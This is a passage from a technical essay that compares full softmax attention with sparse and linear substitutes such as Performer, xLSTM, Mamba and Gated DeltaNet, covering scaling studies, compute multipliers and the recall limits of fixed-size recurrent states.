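Performer's Long Range Arena results did not predict its collapse. Of these five substitutes, the two simplest forms of sparse attention, which attend only to nearby tokens and a few global ones, did best. The comparison included no full-attention model, so it can't show how close the best substitutes came to full attention. It does show that substitutes can differ greatly after pretraining, even when they score about the same on a small benchmark.

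The task of finding the right document for a question hardly tested whether a model could use distant text, because the answers tended to appear near the start of the documents. The local-block model did as well when it could see only the first block of each document (85.4 compared with 85.0).

### The scaling study

None of these studies varied size systematically. Tay and colleagues did so in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, released in 2022 and published in revised form in 2023. They trained about 100 models, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, with what they counted as ten architectures. The architectures included the standard transformer, Performer, transformers with small modifications, convolutional networks, and the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only part of its feed-forward network.

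The models followed the design of T5, an earlier Google model in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder then writes the output from left to right. In the encoder, each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. In pretraining, the decoder had to fill in short stretches removed from the text. Tay and colleagues chose this setup because some of the architectures can't hide later tokens from earlier ones, which left-to-right models such as GPT-3 must do.

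Tay and colleagues trained every model for $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) steps on C4, a large collection of English web pages, then fine-tuned the models on three sets of language tests. GLUE and SuperGLUE cover various kinds of language understanding, and SQuAD consists of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage.

The paper reports negative log-perplexity, which is the loss with a minus sign, so its −2.16 for the largest Performer appears here as a loss of 2.16. The last column is an estimate of Performer's compute multiplier, interpolated between the transformer's sizes. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of operations per forward pass is roughly the ratio of training compute.

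| Parameters | Transformer, loss | Performer, loss | Transformer, SuperGLUE | Performer, SuperGLUE | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.88 | 56.9 | 48.8 | No match |
| About 60 million | 2.02 | 2.44 | 65.3 | 51.1 | 2.7 |
| About 224 million | 1.75 | 2.23 | 74.0 | 53.4 | 4.9 |
| About 739 million | 1.61 | 2.16 | 78.3 | 52.4 | 13 |

Performer did not keep pace over this range, by the definition used in scaling comparisons. The compute multiplier rose from 2.7 to about 13, and the gap in loss widened from 0.41 to 0.55. The 739-million-parameter Performer had a higher loss than a 60-million-parameter transformer.

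However, Performer was already far behind full attention at 16 million parameters, so it is a poor example of a method that looks as good in small models and falls behind in large ones. After fine-tuning, the smallest transformer outscored the largest Performer on all three sets of tests, with 73.6 against 30.8 on SQuAD. Performer's SQuAD score fell from 37.8 to 30.8 when it grew from 224 million to 739 million parameters. A weak architecture could explain a drop that large, but so could problems in training or fine-tuning the larger model.

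Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each architecture's results, plotted against the logarithm of the number of operations. The slopes of these lines differ from the exponents of a scaling law, and a higher slope means faster improvement.

| Architecture | Slope in pretraining | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Transformer with gated linear units | 0.49 | 0.24 |
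| Funnel Transformer | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.23 | 0.14 |

A line through the transformer's five sizes in the main results, the largest of which has 2.9 billion parameters, reproduces the published pretraining slope, with the loss falling by 0.54 for every tenfold increase in operations. The same calculation gives 0.49 for Performer's four sizes, about twice the published 0.25, and 0.59 for the transformer's four matching sizes. The paper's plots include other versions of Performer, which may account for the lower published figure. Performer still improves more slowly than the transformer on the recalculated slopes, but the gap is much smaller than the published slopes suggest.

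A straight line also hides how the gains changed with size. Successive increases in model size reduced the transformer's loss by 0.45, 0.27 and 0.14, and Performer's by 0.44, 0.21 and 0.07. The two gained almost equally at first, but Performer leveled off sooner. This is the best evidence in the study that Performer scaled poorly in addition to starting out worse.

A low slope in this study can reflect how the researchers enlarged a model as well as what the architecture can do. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had an even lower pretraining slope than Performer, yet mixtures of experts later became a standard choice for very large models, including DeepSeek-V3. Tay and colleagues noted that they had scaled the largest Switch Transformer poorly and told readers to take that result "with a pinch of salt".

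### From Performer to GPT-3

Concluding from this study that sparse and linear attention lag behind full attention at GPT-3's size requires assuming that Performer represents both families, that the result carries over to a left-to-right language model, and that the trend continues far beyond the sizes tested.

The poor result for Performer itself is credible because Xiong and colleagues found much the same with different software, data and training. They measured perplexities of 5.58 for Performer and 3.39 for local blocks, a gap in loss of 0.50. In the 2022 study, the gaps between Performer and full attention were 0.48 and 0.55 at the two largest sizes.

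Both studies used Performer's ReLU version, a reasonable choice because it had worked well for Choromanski and colleagues on proteins. Their results are evidence about only that design, which lacks the decay and the delta rule of later linear attention. Later scaling studies of models with gates reach different results.

In the 2023 version of their study, Tay and colleagues wrote, "we do not claim that our findings hold within a subcategory", and gave efficient transformers as their example.

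The study provides no evidence about sparse attention, because none of its architectures used a sparse pattern. The closest was the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence as it passes through the encoder and applies full attention to what is left. It scaled nearly as well as the transformer. Xiong and colleagues tested sparse patterns alongside Performer, and the simplest patterns were among the best models while Performer was the worst. A failure of Performer is therefore not evidence that sparse attention fails. GPT-3 used a locally banded form of sparse attention, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

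Applying the result to GPT-3 also means moving from an encoder-decoder that fills in missing text to a model that only predicts the next token, where Performer might do better or worse. Part of the gap between Performer and the T5-style transformer could come from how they represent word order. The transformer adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens. Performer never computes those scores individually, so it can't use this method in the same form and has to represent position another way.

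Tuning could account for another part. All the architectures used the same optimizer and number of steps, in a setup that Google had developed for the transformer. Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that settings that suit the standard transformer can hide another design's advantage. Tay and colleagues acknowledged that "unexplored hyperparameter settings and other tricks" might get a model to work at larger sizes. Xiong and colleagues got a reasonable perplexity from Performer only after they moved a normalization step to the start of each part of the layer.

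The texts were too short for linear attention to save much computation. T5's standard length was 512 tokens, and the operation counts are consistent with that. At a width of 1,024, the attention scores and sums for 512 tokens add $512/(6 \times 1{,}024)$, or about 8%, to the operations in the rest of an encoder layer, and Performer needs some of that for its own calculations. In the published counts, the largest Performer used 32.8 trillion operations per forward pass and the transformer 34.3 trillion, a saving of 4.4%. Matching the two models on compute could not plausibly have closed a gap in loss of 0.55. The saving would have been far larger with much longer texts. The short texts also make Performer's result look worse in one respect, because its fixed-size state had less to store than it would have with 10,000 tokens. Very long documents overfilling the state therefore can't have been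 the main cause of its failure here.

The study used the same amount of training data at every model size. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ is then constant, so the loss can't fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$ however large the model becomes. Performer's curve could have flattened because additional parameters helped it less, or because it learned less from each token and was approaching a higher floor. More data would help in the second case. Distinguishing these explanations would require training each size on several amounts of text. Tay and colleagues expected the amount of pretraining data to matter less in their study than in Chinchilla's, because they fine-tuned each model until it stopped improving. That argument applies to the test scores but not to the pretraining loss.

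Finally, GPT-3 is far larger than the largest Performer, with 175 billion parameters compared with 739 million. If Tay and colleagues used T5's standard batch of 128 texts, each of their models trained on about 34 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. At six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 would then have taken about 2,000 times as much training compute as the largest Performer. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits disagreed by a factor of 14 or more over much shorter extrapolations, even though those fits used many more runs than the four Performer sizes here.

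### The case for caution

Despite these gaps, the study by Tay and colleagues shows that a substitute can match full attention in small models and fall behind in large ones. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search that combines attention with convolutions, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size, 2.45 compared with 2.47. At the largest size its loss was higher, 1.55 compared with 1.49, although it used 12% more operations. The loss of a network of lightweight convolutions was 0.03 higher than the transformer's at the smallest size and 0.26 higher at the largest. Researchers at the time often reported results for a new design at a single size, which can't show whether it falls behind as it grows.

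The 2022 scaling study advised caution about changing the attention mechanism in an expensive training run. The 2022 version of the paper called Performer and MLP-Mixer, a design without attention, "generally high risk options". The 2023 version kept the advice but dropped the names. Both versions suggest that this risk might explain why most leading language models still used fairly standard transformers. The advice was sensible for a model trained on short texts. Even at GPT-3's context length, a substitute could have saved at most about 1.4% of the operations, too little to justify risking the whole run.

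Tay, the study's first author, put the general point more strongly in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, an essay on his website. He wrote that many modifications to transformers do not scale, citing this study as evidence, and that ideas which are excellent at small scale could "fail miserably" with more compute. He also warned that researchers might discard an idea because it makes little difference in small models when it would have been valuable in large ones. Testing every idea at 100 million, 1 billion and then 10 billion parameters would settle many such cases, but he thought the cost could be prohibitive.

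Neither version of the study mentions GPT-3, and the essay reports no test of linear or sparse attention at that size. The closest statement in any of them to the claim that these methods fall behind at GPT-3's size is "high risk," a judgment about how to spend a training budget when there is little evidence. That judgment rests on four Performer models that were behind from the start, and the claim is an extrapolation from those models. For linear attention, it assumes that every other design shares Performer's problems. The study provides nothing to extrapolate from for sparse attention.

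## Scaling studies of models with no softmax attention

Performer fell further behind full attention as it grew, but studies of later linear designs haven't found this. At up to 7 billion parameters, models built entirely from newer linear-attention layers usually had lower loss than full-attention models. In two studies that tested several sizes up to 7 billion parameters, the linear models' lead at equal compute shrank as the models grew. Operation counts can explain most or all of that decline, because attention takes a smaller share of the compute in a wider model, so replacing it saves less.

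### Three linear designs in 2024

*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three linear designs with LLaMA, Meta's transformer. Old entries in the state fade at a fixed rate in TNL, at a rate computed from the text in HGRN2, and not at all in cosFormer2. Shen and colleagues trained each design at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese text in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

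For each amount of compute $C$, they took the lowest loss that a model of any size had reached. They then fitted a power law without an irreducible loss, $L = \beta C^{-\alpha}$, in which $\alpha$ is the slope. The fitted model sizes and token counts imply that $C$ is in petaflop-days, or units of $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. On that reading, the formulas give these losses:

| Design | Decay | Slope | Loss at $10^{20}$ operations | Loss at $10^{22}$ operations |
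|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Full attention | 0.0798 | 3.67 | 2.54 |
| TNL | Fixed | 0.0768 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| HGRN2 | Depends on the text | 0.0753 | 3.44 | 2.43 |
| cosFormer2 | None | 0.0756 | 3.55 | 2.51 |

All three linear designs had a lower fitted loss than LLaMA over this range, but LLaMA's curve was the steepest. LLaMA needed about 2.2 times as much compute as HGRN2 to reach the same loss at the lower end of the range and 1.7 times as much at the upper end. If the curves continued unchanged, LLaMA would overtake cosFormer2 at about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, slightly less than GPT-3's training took, but would overtake HGRN2 and TNL only beyond $10^{26}$. The claim that linear attention lags at GPT-3's scale would then hold only for cosFormer2, the one linear design without decay.

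The fits are too weak to support such long projections. The largest runs used only about $10^{22}$ operations, and models of every size and design had the same fixed learning rate. The LLaMA baseline's results also depended heavily on its shape. At 1 billion parameters, changing it from 32 layers of width 1,536 to 24 layers of width 1,792 lowered its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 26.2 to 19.8. The three linear models scored between 21.0 and 21.7, so LLaMA did worse than all of them with the first shape and better with the second.

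### xLSTM against a Llama-style transformer

The study by Beck and colleagues is much larger. They trained 672 models, 380 of them xLSTMs and 292 of them transformers in the style of Meta's Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text, mostly in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The largest run took $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. All the runs together took $3.2 \times 10^{23}$, about as many as training GPT-3.

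The two designs differ mainly in the mixing layer, which moves information between tokens. The transformer uses full attention there, and xLSTM uses mLSTM, the gated matrix memory without a delta rule. Beck and colleagues trained both with the same optimizer, data and schedule.

They trained one set of models at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, from 22 to 2,200. In this set, xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute that the data covered, a range of more than four orders of magnitude. For each ratio, they also fitted a power law without an irreducible loss:

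| Training tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer slope | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 | |
| xLSTM slope | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The slopes hardly change with the ratio, so xLSTM keeps improving at nearly the same rate under long training. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal for its training budget because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, and this requires a design that keeps improving.

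At every ratio, however, the transformer's slope is slightly steeper. xLSTM's lead therefore comes from the offset between the curves, and it would shrink with scale if these slopes held. The transformer needs some multiple of xLSTM's compute to match it, and each thousandfold increase in compute would reduce that multiple by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6. The slopes are published to only three decimal places, so a difference of 0.001 could be mostly rounding.

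### Why xLSTM did better

In a second set of runs, Beck and colleagues fixed the compute budget and varied the model size. They repeated this for contexts of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Their fitted formulas give the following best sizes for a budget of $10^{20}$ operations:

| Context | Transformer, parameters | Transformer, training tokens | xLSTM, parameters | xLSTM, training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
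| 2,048 | 810 million | 21.0 billion | 1,110 million | 16.2 billion |
| 8,192 | 720 million | 17.7 billion | 1,050 million | 17.6 billion |
| 16,384 | 610 million | 15.4 billion | 1,050 million | 17.0 billion |

As the context gets longer, attention uses up more of the transformer's budget, so the best transformer is smaller and trains on less text. The best xLSTM model stays nearly the same. (The losses themselves aren't comparable between context lengths, because longer sequences can hold longer documents, which changes the mix of text.)

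Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's lead to its mixing layer, which uses less compute and so leaves more for the rest of the model. When they plotted loss against size for the best model at each compute budget, both designs fell close to a single line. Larger models therefore had lower loss whichever design they used, and the same budget allowed for a larger model with xLSTM.

The operation counts support this explanation. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 48% to the other computation in a 720-million-parameter transformer, while mLSTM adds about 1% in xLSTM. The computation saved is almost exactly enough to train a model 45% larger on the same number of tokens. At 16,384 tokens, attention adds about 94% in a transformer of the best size, so with the same total computation the xLSTM model can be about 70% larger and train on 10% more text.

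Using less compute to mix tokens may not fully explain xLSTM's advantage, because xLSTM was also ahead at a context length of 2,048 tokens, where attention adds only about 10% to the compute. xLSTM may learn slightly more from each token, or the training settings may have suited it better.

### Why the lead shrinks with size

The same operation counts can explain most of the difference in slope. At a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 62% to the other computation in the smallest transformer trained at fixed ratios (162 million parameters) and about 16% in the largest (6.9 billion). mLSTM adds about 1% at both sizes. For the same number of parameters and training tokens, the transformer therefore needs 1.60 times as much compute as xLSTM at the small size and 1.15 times at the large one.

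The transformer's disadvantage shrinks as it grows, which makes its loss fall faster when plotted against compute. At 22 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer takes about 1,600 times as much training compute as the smallest. With a slope of 0.048, the shrinking disadvantage adds about

$$0.048 \times \frac{\ln(1.60/1.15)}{\ln 1{,}600} \approx 0.002$$

to the transformer's slope. The measured differences are between 0.001 and 0.003.

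The effect is larger in the fits by Shen and colleagues, whose smallest models had a width of 512. By their count, attention multiplies the transformer's compute by 3.7 at that width and by 1.3 at a width of 4,096. The same calculation adds roughly 0.01 to LLaMA's slope, which is more than its lead of 0.003 to 0.0045 over the linear designs.

So the shallower slopes aren't good evidence that these linear models learn less as they grow. But in a model of GPT-3's width trained on 8,192 tokens at a time, attention would add only about 6% to the computation. A linear model could gain a larger lead only by reaching a lower loss with the same parameters and data, or by training on longer texts.

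### Objections to the xLSTM study

The baseline is plain multi-head attention, whereas many recent transformers use grouped-query attention, which shares keys and values between heads. This difference matters less for training than it may seem, because the number of operations for the attention scores and weighted sums depends on the number of query heads, which grouped-query attention doesn't reduce. It does reduce the parameters used for keys and values, but developers can use those elsewhere in the model.

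The choice of baseline matters more for the speed comparisons. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the largest xLSTM model generated each token faster than the smallest transformer, but that transformer had the largest possible key-value cache. A transformer with sliding windows in most of its layers, such as Olmo 3, would be a stronger competitor in both training and generation, and Beck and colleagues didn't test one.

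The training recipe also came from an earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM model. The 2022 study had the opposite problem, because it trained Performer with settings developed for a transformer. Beck and colleagues did tune the learning rates for selected model sizes. They also found that the best transformer size grows as compute to the power 0.575, close to the 0.571 that an independent study measured using a similar learning-rate schedule. This is a good sign that their transformer scaled normally, but it doesn't show that its loss was as low as possible.

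Beck and colleagues measured only loss and relied on earlier research, mostly on transformers, to link loss to performance on other tasks. The 2024 comparison provides some direct evidence for linear models, whose lower loss came with higher scores on general tests but not on recall. At 7 billion parameters, the three linear designs averaged 57.9% to 58.8% on seven tests of common sense and reading, compared with 56.7% for LLaMA. But they scored only 21 to 31 on a test of finding a fact in a long text, where LLaMA scored 60.

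Three of the five authors work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, so they have an interest in the result. However, Beck and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2026, a leading peer-reviewed conference, and published the code and data for their analysis. An independent group could therefore refit the curves without repeating the training, but it would have to train new models to test whether the baseline was weak.

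The study's models go up to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. The gap in training compute is smaller, since the study's largest run used about 27% as much as GPT-3. Beck and colleagues also extrapolated their fits to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's size. For each model size, the table below divides the compute that the best training plan requires for a transformer by the compute it requires for an xLSTM. If models of equal size have equal loss, as the shared line suggests, this ratio is the transformer's compute multiplier.

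| Parameters | Context 2,048 | Context 8,192, main fit | Context 8,192, fit with fewer budgets | Context 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 175 billion | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The fits agree fairly well at 1 billion parameters, which is within the range of the data, but not at 175 billion. In one of the two fits for 8,192 tokens, the transformer's requirement is 1.3 times xLSTM's, and in the other the two are almost identical. The fit for 2,048 tokens gives xLSTM a larger advantage than either, which is implausible because attention takes the least compute at that length. The training runs behind these fits used at most $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and a transformer with 175 billion parameters would need over 2,000 times as many. The extrapolations don't show xLSTM falling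 behind at GPT-3's size, but they are too uncertain to rule it out.

### Mamba-3, RWKV and a small counterexample

A comparison at equal parameters and training data leaves out linear models' advantage of needing less computation. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four linear models and a transformer at each of four sizes, all on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048.

Mamba-3 makes three main changes to Mamba-2. First, each new entry in its state combines the current token with the one before it. Second, the model can rotate the contents of its state as well as let them fade, which helps it track things that alternate, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. The third change, called MIMO, is used only in a stronger variant and writes four vectors per token, instead of one, into the same state. During generation, this uses arithmetic capacity that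 would otherwise be idle while the chip waits for memory. Lahoti and colleagues made the feed-forward networks in this variant slightly smaller to keep the number of parameters the same.

The table shows how far each linear model's loss was below the transformer's, calculated from the published perplexities.

| Parameters | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
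| 180 million | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 440 million | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 880 million | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

All four designs had a lower loss than the transformer at every size. The leads of Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are mostly small enough to be noise. Mamba-3 MIMO's lead is larger and stays nearly constant as the model grows more than eightfold. At 1.5 billion parameters, this variant also averaged 57.6% on a set of language tests, compared with 55.4% for the transformer. These results are the strongest evidence here that a linear model can learn more from the same data, and the advantage shows no sign of fading with size. But the range of sizes is narrow, and Lahoti and colleagues used the same amount of data for every size, so the results don't establish a scaling law.

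Comparing models with equal parameter counts also leaves out differences in speed. In training, the MIMO version of the mixing layer takes about twice as long as the ordinary one. In a separate test, the MIMO model took 1.6 times as long as a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to read a prompt of 16,384 tokens. But when the test also included generating text, the MIMO model's total time was less than a sixth of the Llama model's.

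The 2023 version of RWKV, a recurrent relative of linear attention, did worse than a full-attention transformer but didn't fall further behind as compute grew. Saunders, Ren and He (2026) compared the two in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*. They mainly studied an RWKV variant that passes signals as on-off pulses, and trained ordinary RWKV models as a baseline. They found the best model size at four compute budgets and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture.

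| Training compute | Transformer, loss | RWKV, loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{17}$ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 0.168 |
| $1 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 0.166 |
| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 0.151 |
| $1 \times 10^{19}$ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 0.164 |

Interpolating between the transformer's results gives RWKV a compute multiplier of 3.0 at the second budget, 3.4 at the third and 2.6 at the fourth, a large offset with no clear trend. Performer's multiplier grew almost fivefold over a similar increase in compute, so a linear model can start well behind without scaling as badly as Performer. Saunders and colleagues used short texts of 1,024 tokens and ran each baseline configuration only once. Their largest budget was less than a thousandth of the largest run in the xLSTM study.

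In one small experiment, however, Gated DeltaNet lost its lead over softmax attention as models got wider. In *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026), its perplexity was 2.79 points lower than softmax attention's at a width of 128, 2.55 lower at 256 and 1.12 lower at 512, but 0.10 higher at 1,024. The paper's explanation is that decay and the delta rule help most when a narrow model limits what attention can do. The full design also contains softmax attention, and these models were tiny, so this isn't a clean test of purely linear models. The result is consistent with that of Lahoti and colleagues, who found that Gated DeltaNet had a clear lead only at the smallest size, though in their models it didn't fall behind at up to 1.5 billion parameters.

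### The largest fair comparison

A fair comparison requires training both designs on the same data and matching their size or compute. The largest matched pair in the xLSTM study is an xLSTM with 6.87 billion parameters and a transformer with 6.86 billion. Nvidia's 2024 comparison of Mamba models with a transformer went up to 8 billion. Merrill and colleagues' scaling runs included a purely linear model that also had a lower loss than the transformer, but it reached only about 1 billion parameters.

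Fair comparisons therefore provide good evidence about models with no softmax attention only up to 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-3 has more than 20 times as many. Even if a purely linear model performed well at 100 billion parameters, we would still need a transformer trained on the same data to compare it with, and training both would be expensive.

Developers also have little reason to pay for that test if they expect to keep some attention layers. Lahoti and colleagues, who designed one of the strongest purely linear models, predict that linear layers will mostly serve in hybrids, because their fixed-size state is naturally weak at retrieving details.

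## Why equal loss can hide weaker recall

In a 2024 comparison by Shen and colleagues, linear-attention models matched full attention's loss but were worse at finding facts in a long text. This can happen because average loss counts every token equally, and a model can predict most tokens from grammar, topic and nearby words. Suppose that 5% of tokens repeat exact text from much earlier, and that a linear model's loss on those tokens is 0.15 higher than a full-attention model's. This raises its average loss by only 0.0075, which it can offset with a loss about 0.008 lower on the other 95%.

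### Measuring loss token by token

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) found this kind of cancellation in real models. They compared three models with about 1 billion parameters: a transformer, a linear model with only Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid of the two. Averaged over all tokens, the transformer and the linear model had about the same loss, especially late in training. But on tokens that completed a five-token sequence already seen in the text, the linear model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the other two models, so it typically gave the right token 10% to 18% less probability. On nouns, verbs and similar words that didn't repeat earlier text, the linear model did better than the transformer.

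They also compared two 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, on prose, code and markup. In prose, the hybrid's loss was lower than Olmo 3's by 0.038 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and by 0.024 on function words, such as "the" and "of". This gap almost disappeared on long runs of repeated text. It was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, because a closing bracket depends on which bracket is still open, and a model can use attention to look that up.

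Olmo Hybrid probably kept up on repeated text because a quarter of its layers use full attention, the same share as in Olmo 3. Correctly predicting repeated text is also only a rough sign of copying, because a model may know a common phrase from training. Still, *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the research institute where Li and Merrill work, calls a single overall loss "too blunt" for comparing these architectures.

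Earlier researchers had reached a similar conclusion with a test called associative recall. The model reads pairs such as A 2, B 8, C 4, then sees B again and has to answer 8. In a harder version, it has to recall the numbers for several letters in the same text. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) reports that some recurrent models that did well with one question fell behind transformers with several.

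In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) connected this test to ordinary text. They trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which mix tokens using learned filters. The attention models had lower perplexity, by up to 2.1 points. About 82% of the gap came from the roughly 6% of tokens that required recalling a pair of words from earlier in the text. On such tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion. The 82% figure applies to these 2023 designs and doesn't carry over to models with gates and the delta rule, which often match attention models in average loss.

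### How much a fixed-size state can hold

A simple counting argument shows why some loss of recall is unavoidable. If a model's state has $s$ bits, it can take at most $2^s$ different values. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible texts of $n$ tokens. If $V^n$ is larger than $2^s$, at least two different texts leave the model in the same state. The model then has to continue both in the same way, so it can't copy both correctly. To copy every possible text of $n$ tokens, it needs

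$$s \ge n \log_2 V$$

A 128 by 128 state with 16 bits per number holds 262,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token of an arbitrary text takes 16 bits, so one head can store at most 16,384 tokens. Neither training nor a better update rule can raise this limit. A key-value cache avoids it by growing with the text.

However, this limit is very high. A model of GPT-3's shape has 9,216 heads, whose states together have enough bits to store about 151 million arbitrary tokens. Real models fail at far fewer tokens because they don't come close to using every bit.

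A linear layer faces a tighter limit because of how it reads its state. A head returns $S^\top q$, so what it returns for one key constrains what it can return for others. An additive state avoids interference only if the keys are perpendicular, and 128 dimensions allow at most 128 perpendicular keys. The delta rule can eventually separate keys that overlap, provided they are linearly independent, but there can be at most 128 of those too. Any further key is a linear combination of those 128, so the values already stored for them determine what the head returns for it.

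A model can store more than 128 pairs if it only needs to recall a value well enough to pick it from a set of candidates. The table gives approximate results for one head with an additive state, assuming that keys and values point in random directions and that the candidates are all the stored values.

| Stored pairs | Chance that the correct value is the closest match |
|---|---|
| 250 | Over 99.9% |
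| 500 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 23% |

Recall therefore gets worse gradually as the text grows, and a test with short texts may not reveal any weakness.

Full attention doesn't need perpendicular keys. In the earlier example with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and values 10 and 20, an additive state returned 22 for the first key instead of 10. If a softmax head uses the query $(12.5, 0)$ and we ignore the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the keys score 12.5 and 7.5. The first key then gets 148 times as much weight as the second, and the head returns 10.07. The model can separate keys that are close together by making its queries longer, and the number of dimensions doesn't cap how many keys it can tell apart.

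Adding heads and layers lets a linear model store more information but doesn't remove the limit. Each head has its own state, and a later layer can combine what several heads return, which averages out some of the interference. But a full-attention model's cache also grows with the number of heads and layers, so a larger linear model has no more memory relative to a full-attention model of the same size. With keys and values of length 128, the linear model's states are as large as the full-attention cache for 64 tokens at any width and depth, as they were for GPT-3's shape.

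Designers can change this ratio. Olmo Hybrid stores values twice as long as its keys, and related attention models may share keys and values between heads. Merrill and colleagues calculate that the state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid takes about 1 megabyte. For a text of 32,000 tokens, the cache of a grouped-query attention layer with eight key-value heads takes 121 times as much, so the Gated DeltaNet state uses as much memory as about 270 tokens in that cache.

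If the question comes at the end of a long document, a linear layer may already have lost the answer, as may methods that delete old tokens from a cache. If the question comes first, the layer can use it to identify the answer and store that answer strongly.

Softmax attention can have an advantage over linear attention even when the text contains only one relevant item. Duranthon and colleagues proved this for a task in which the input is a sequence of random vectors and the answer depends on only one of them. The model has to learn the hidden direction that marks that vector. Softmax attention reaches the lowest error any method could achieve, but linear attention does not. Its weights grow only in proportion to how well each vector matches the hidden direction, so the irrelevant vectors add up to noise. The proof covers a single layer with no decay or delta rule, which is much simpler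 than a trained language model.

Duranthon and colleagues attribute the advantage to both the exponential and the normalization, which divides the weights so that they add up to one. The exact form of the normalization may matter less. When Mongaras and Larson replaced the softmax denominator with the length of the output vector in models of about 300 million parameters, the loss curve closely followed that of ordinary softmax attention.

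### Copying, phone books and Nvidia's comparison

In *Simple Linear Attention Language Models Balance the Recall-Throughput Tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved that a recurrent model can solve associative recall with many questions only if its state grows in proportion to the length of the text. In their experiments, designs with larger states generally recalled more but generated text more slowly. Their design, Based, combines linear attention with a short sliding window, and developers can adjust the size of either part to trade speed for recall.

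In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the model's size, while a model with a fixed-size state can't. When they trained small models to copy random strings, transformers learned from fewer examples than Mamba and other recurrent models and were better at copying strings longer than those in training.

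Jelassi and colleagues then compared released Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same dataset. At a given size, Mamba had slightly lower perplexity, but Pythia was better at copying passages and looking up numbers in a phone book. With a long enough phone book, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Because the models differed mainly in architecture, this is strong evidence that lower average loss doesn't guarantee better recall.

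Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia tested the same question at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). They trained Mamba, Mamba-2, a hybrid and a transformer, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same data for up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The Mamba models without attention matched or exceeded the transformer on many standard tests, but did worse at phone-book lookup and at tasks that depend on examples in the prompt. When the phone book was too long for them, they often gave a number that shared several digits with the correct one, as one might expect if stored entries interfered with each other.

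Some of the deficit shrank with more training. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the purely recurrent models were far behind the transformer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was about 1.4 points behind. Part of the early gap therefore arose because the recurrent models were slower to learn the test's format, not because of a fixed limit on what they could store.

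The hybrid scored higher than the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Its layers were 7% attention, 43% Mamba-2 and 50% feed-forward, and that small share of attention was enough to fix most of the weakness in recall.

These results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to particular models, because none of the studies tested Gated DeltaNet or KDA, which came later and manage their states more carefully. But the newer designs still have a fixed-size state and still show the weakness in tests. In the lookup test by Merrill and colleagues, a small Gated DeltaNet model was correct only 83% of the time with a list of 64 bits. Even a 16 by 16 state has enough room for 64 bits, so what a model learns to store can matter more than its theoretical capacity.

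### Does full attention have to take quadratic time?

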